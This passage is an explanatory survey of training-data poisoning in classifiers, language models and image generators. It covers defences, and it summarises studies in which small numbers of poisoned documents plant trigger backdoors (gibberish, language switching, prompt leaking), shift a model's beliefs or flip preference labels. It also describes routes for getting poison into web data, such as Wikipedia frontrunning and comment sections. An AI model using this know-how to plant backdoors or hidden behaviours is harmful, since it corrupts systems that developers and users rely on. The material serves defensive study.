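Some defences reduce the influence of unusual examples during training. With a *trimmed loss*, the developer trains on only the $h$ examples that the model currently fits best:

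$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{S\subset D,\;|S|=h}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

In the number-line example, 20 poisons at −10 moved the average of the "+" class from 1 to −0.83. The poisons are still much further from −0.83 than the genuine examples are. If the developer drops the 20 examples furthest from this average and recalculates, the average returns to 1.

Looking for poisons among the training examples with the highest loss works well against availability attacks on simple models, which can't fit both the poisons and the clean data. It should work less well against clean-label attacks on deep networks, which can fit the poisons easily, so the examples with the highest loss may be genuine images that are hard to recognise.

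*Differential privacy* limits the influence of every example, not just unusual ones. It was designed to stop a trained model from revealing anyone's personal data, but a model that barely depends on any one example is also hard to poison with a few. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. In its simplest form, the guarantee for $k$ poisons is

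$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer after poisoning}]\;\le\;e^{k\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{wrong answer on clean data}]$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and clean training gets the target wrong 1% of the time. Ten poisons can raise this to at most 2.7%, but with 47 the limit passes 100% and the guarantee is empty.

Differential privacy can in principle protect against either goal. According to Rose and Oprea, researchers used it to certify overall accuracy in 2019 and extended the analysis to individual inputs in 2023. But its limit on the damage grows so quickly with the number of poisons that it is mainly useful against a targeted attacker who can add only a handful. In Geiping and colleagues' test with 500 poisons, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time with enough noise to lower accuracy by 22 points.

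### Controlling where the data comes from

A developer can also make poisoning harder without knowing what the attacker wants. Every poisoning attack needs some access to the training data, so limiting how much data an attacker can add or change helps against all of them.

One such control is to record where each example came from, who labelled it and when it changed. Shan and colleagues suggest combining these records with forensics, so that a developer who finds the poisons can drop an unreliable supplier or secure a compromised server. They warn that false positives could lead to false accusations. Even at 99% precision, one in 100 flagged examples is clean, so acting on a pattern across many examples would be safer than acting on a single one.

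Records also help when data changes after someone has checked it. An attacker who breaks into a server after the developer has filtered the data, but before training begins, bypasses the filter. The developer can catch this by storing a cryptographic hash of every approved file, a short code that changes if the file does, and checking the files against their hashes when training starts. The same check would catch images replaced through expired domains, the weakness in LAION-400M, but not images that were already poisoned when the collectors first recorded them.

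Limiting each contributor's influence can make certificates more useful. If each account can submit at most five examples, a prediction that withstands 159 additions is safe from any 31 accounts working together. A developer could also put all of an account's examples in the same part of the training data, then train one voting model on each part. A malicious contributor could then spoil only one model, however many examples they sent, and the certificate would apply to a number of contributors instead of a number of examples. An attacker could respond to either measure by opening more accounts, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get.

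## How do the goals differ when the target is a language or image-generation model?

Limiting what each contributor can add works only if the developer knows who the contributors are, but developers of large language models train mostly on text that strangers have put on the web. Language and image-generation models also produce text or pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so "every input", "one input" and "label" need new definitions.

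### What counts as an input and a label

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict each token $x_t$ from the ones before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In language-model pretraining, the earlier tokens are the input and the next token is the label. Anyone whose web page enters the training set has therefore written both, so the distinction between label flipping and clean-label poisoning disappears. The distinction returns in a later stage of training, when people label which of two answers they prefer.

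An image generator learns to produce a picture from a caption, so the caption is the input and the picture is the label. An artist who alters a picture but keeps its caption therefore changes the label in a generator's training data, whereas the same edit would change the input in a classifier's.

A single input is a less useful target in a generative model than in a classifier, because users can phrase the same request in many ways. The attacker usually targets a topic instead, or plants a backdoor that works whatever the request.

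| Goal | Language model | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Predicts ordinary text less well | Draws worse pictures for every prompt |
| Subpopulation | Favours one brand whenever a user compares it with its rival | Draws the wrong thing whenever a prompt mentions dogs |
| Targeted | Gives a wrong answer to one question | Draws the wrong thing for one exact prompt |
| Backdoor | Produces gibberish after a trigger phrase | Draws the attacker's picture after a trigger phrase |

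### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poison a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran every combination three times.

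Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives to a typical token, so gibberish has a high perplexity. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

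The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack didn't require more poisoned documents for the largest model, even though that model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one.

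A likely reason is that almost no clean document contains the trigger, so extra clean text doesn't contradict the poison. In the earlier example of a model that divides its data into 100 groups, the attacker had to outnumber the genuine labels in one group. A trigger creates a new group with almost no genuine labels to outnumber.

The number of poisons still depends on how the developer trains. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. A success rate above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90.

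The gibberish attack in Souly and colleagues' experiment is a backdoor, although they call it "denial of service", which sounds like an availability attack. The models wrote coherently when the trigger was absent. In a separate test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a language-switching backdoor, accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. To spoil the model for everybody, an attacker would have to get the trigger into everybody's prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can make a language model worse in general.

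Souly and colleagues' work doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for a more complicated backdoor, and they leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that making a model produce gibberish is a much simpler goal than making it steal data, and that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the most advanced models.

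### Making a language model worse at everything

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the availability question directly. They pretrained pairs of models that were identical except that one trained on data with a share $\varepsilon$ of poison, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

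$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The damage depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so an attacker has to add more poison as the dataset grows. If the damage is proportional to that share raised to the power $a$, cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth when $a$ is 1 and to a ten-thousandth when $a$ is 2.

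Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A small share of poison moves the trained parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The parameters started at the minimum of the loss on clean data, where the loss curve is flat, so a small move raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

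Halder and colleagues' proposed explanation is that language contains many rare patterns that a model learns slowly. They illustrate it with a simplified model in which each training example provides information about only one parameter. One poisoned example can dominate a parameter that has only a few clean examples, but its effect is diluted if there are thousands. Subpopulation attacks on classifiers need so little poison for a similar reason. The researchers present the link from this simplified model to real language models as a hypothesis.

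The experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for very small shares, so it can't predict exactly what 250 documents would do to ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added noise to training data for translation and language modelling and found that both tolerated moderate corruption. This also suggests that general damage takes a lot of poison.

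### Four goals in one experiment

People rarely use a pretrained model directly. The developer first fine-tunes it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers with the better one labelled, often using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). An attack on pretraining has to survive both stages.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared four goals under the same conditions. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then ran both later training stages on clean data. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant.

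| Goal | Trigger | What the poisoned assistant does | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Replies with random characters | Up to 100% of replies are gibberish |
| Prompt leaking | Yes | Repeats everything in its prompt | Models above 1 billion parameters leak more than clean models do under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | Answers a harmful request | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
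| Belief change | No | Prefers one product, or states a false fact | Models favour the attacker's choice more often |

None of these is a general availability attack. Changing a belief is most like a subpopulation attack, because it needs no trigger and affects every user who asks about the topic.

Later training probably removed the jailbreak because that training is meant to stop models from answering harmful requests. Nothing in it specifically teaches a model not to write gibberish after an odd phrase. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models had too little training to learn such a complex behaviour. With the trigger, the models often produced incoherent text, so the poison had changed their behaviour without making them give usable answers to harmful requests.

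One of Souly and colleagues' tests supports the first explanation. They took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo and to almost zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

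*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that such attacks survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for three of their four goals, but Souly and colleagues say they didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack with less poison. It still worked after later training when 0.001% of the original training data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned. That is more than twice as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, so the two results are compatible.

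### Changing what a model believes about one topic

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured belief change at several model sizes and poisoning budgets. They wrote questions and answers that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault, and added them to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then checked how often each model gave the attacker's choice the higher probability in new comparisons. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

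Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be estimated. The table's last two columns give the increase over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
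| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The first two models saw similar amounts of poison and changed by similar amounts, although the share of poison differed by a factor of ten. The same is true of the next two. Belief change therefore seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share, much as backdoors do. Ordinary web text probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so little of it contradicts the poison. A belief that millions of pages discuss might be harder to change.

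Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the change caused by 0.1% poison, and the largest model kept 14%. Each score comes from 60 comparisons, so a 2.6-point difference amounts to fewer than two answers and could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that belief change persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using different topics and later training. The two studies don't establish how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

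An attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data can target one kind of task instead of one belief. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned examples to make three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters insert an unwanted detail, such as a name, into their answers on one task. The attack succeeded 16–26% of the time when the detail was meant to appear once and 44–67% when it was meant to appear several times. On another task, increasing the number of poisoned examples from ten to twenty raised the success rate of one version of the attack from 4.8% to 28.6%.

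The most worrying topic attacks make a model give false medical information. Alber and colleagues reported one in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that standard benchmarks did not detect. Errors on one topic may hardly change the overall score, just as errors on a small group may hardly change a classifier's overall test accuracy.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack with a similar effect, in which the attacker edited 1.1% of a trained model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The attack requires access to the model itself, so it isn't data poisoning, but it shows that a model can be wrong about specific facts without any other visible damage.

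### Getting poison into web-scale data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to insert poison. A *split-view* attack uses expired domains, as in the LAION-400M example. In a *frontrunning* attack, the attacker edits Wikipedia just before somebody takes a snapshot. Volunteers may reverse the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot.

Zhang and colleagues report that an attacker could change at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the tokens in their training data, so they estimate that the attacker could control up to 0.27% of all the tokens. The share depends heavily on the dataset. In Dolma 3, a more recent collection, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004% of the collection.

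Graf and colleagues studied a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers take their data from, and followed them through the filters used for Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
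| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would need to visit about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, or post only about 6,300 times if they could find the pages with comments in advance. Website owners may block many of these posts, and Graf and colleagues didn't test the attack on live sites.

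The comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, which affects some goals more than others. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The evidence that a small amount of poison is enough is strongest for gibberish, which is also the easiest poison to remove. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the false claims that get through.

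### Flipping preferences

The closest counterpart to label flipping comes after pretraining, when people compare two answers to the same prompt. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes each comparison as a prompt, two answers, and a label for the preferred one. An attacker flips the label to mark the other answer as better. The text doesn't change, and a reader may not notice the flip, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better.

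In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer uses these labels to train a reward model $r$, which gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that

$$\Pr[y\text{ preferred to }z]=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,z)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. DPO uses the same labels to train the language model without a separate reward model.

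The formula shows why random flips do limited harm. Suppose people prefer polite answers to rude ones 80% of the time. The reward model should then score polite answers about 1.4 higher. If an attacker flips 20% of all labels at random, polite answers win 68% of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to about 0.75. The model still learns to be polite, but less strongly. Random flips reverse the preference only above 50%, the same limit as in a two-class classifier.

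An attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs to flip far fewer. Suppose 1% of the comparisons concern one product, and people prefer the critical answer in 80 of every 100 of these. Flipping 31 of those 80 labels makes the favourable answer win by 51 to 49. This reverses what the model learns about the product by changing 0.31% of all labels. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), which applies poisoning to this stage, cites Xiao and colleagues' 2012 work on choosing which labels to flip.

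*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models with poisoned preference data in eight scenarios. The poison's effect had a log-linear relationship with its share of the data. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' result, because the share and number of poisoned examples rise together when the dataset stays the same size. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The effect also spread to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data, so blocking the original trigger might not remove the backdoor.

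*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used a similar setup to make models criticise AI whenever a prompt mentioned it. One tenth of the preference pairs were poisoned. To check whether the models had learned the preference, the experimenters compared the probabilities the models gave to the two answers in each pair:

$$m(x)=\log p_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)$$

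A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's choice. On new prompts, the models wrote the attacker's kind of answer more often than before, but not as reliably as the comparison of probabilities would suggest. Ranking two finished answers is easier than writing one of them. The poisoned training still improved the models' scores on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who judged the data by that benchmark would have kept it.

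### One concept in an image generator

*Nightshade* (2023) presents a *prompt-specific* attack on text-to-image models. The attacker tries to corrupt the images a model generates for one concept, such as "dog", rather than all its images. For classifiers, this would be called a subpopulation attack.

Concentrating on one concept helps an attacker because even a large dataset may contain few pictures of it. In a hypothetical dataset of 400 million captioned pictures, 4,000 captions might mention a certain breed of dog. An attacker who added 4,000 poisoned pictures of that breed would control half of its examples, but only 0.001% of the dataset. Controlling half of the examples of every concept would take 400 million poisoned pictures.

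Artists use Nightshade to make small changes to their own pictures before posting them online. While unlearnable examples are meant to be useless for training a classifier, Nightshade is meant to harm an image generator's output for a concept, even when the generator also learned that concept from other people's pictures. Its creators hope that this risk will push developers to pay for licensed data instead of collecting pictures without permission.

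The countermeasures from the experiments on unlearnable examples may not work for image generators. Compression worked in those experiments because a classifier could still recognise a dog in a slightly damaged picture. A generator learns to reproduce its training pictures, so compressing them heavily might remove the poison but teach the model to draw compression artefacts.

### Public campaigns to poison AI

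TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make AI models worse at everything. It encourages people to publish misleading or corrupted material, hoping that future models will train on it and become too unreliable to use. Supporters see this as a protest against companies that take creative work without permission.

TechRadar reports no measured effect on any deployed model. The experiments in this section don't measure one either, because the researchers trained or fine-tuned their own models.

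The campaign's goal is much harder to achieve than a backdoor. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents as long as those that Souly and colleagues used. That many would have to get through the developer's filters, so the campaign would need to publish many more. Its members may also work against each other. If everybody invents a different false answer to the same question, the errors are spread out like random label flips, and the correct answer can remain the most common one. A thousand people who repeated the same false claim about an obscure subject would have a better chance of changing a model's answers, but only about that subject.

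TechRadar also notes that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A corrupted page that would be a negligible share of a trillion tokens could make up a noticeable share of a small medical dataset, so the campaign could do more damage to these models than to the chatbots it is meant to ruin.
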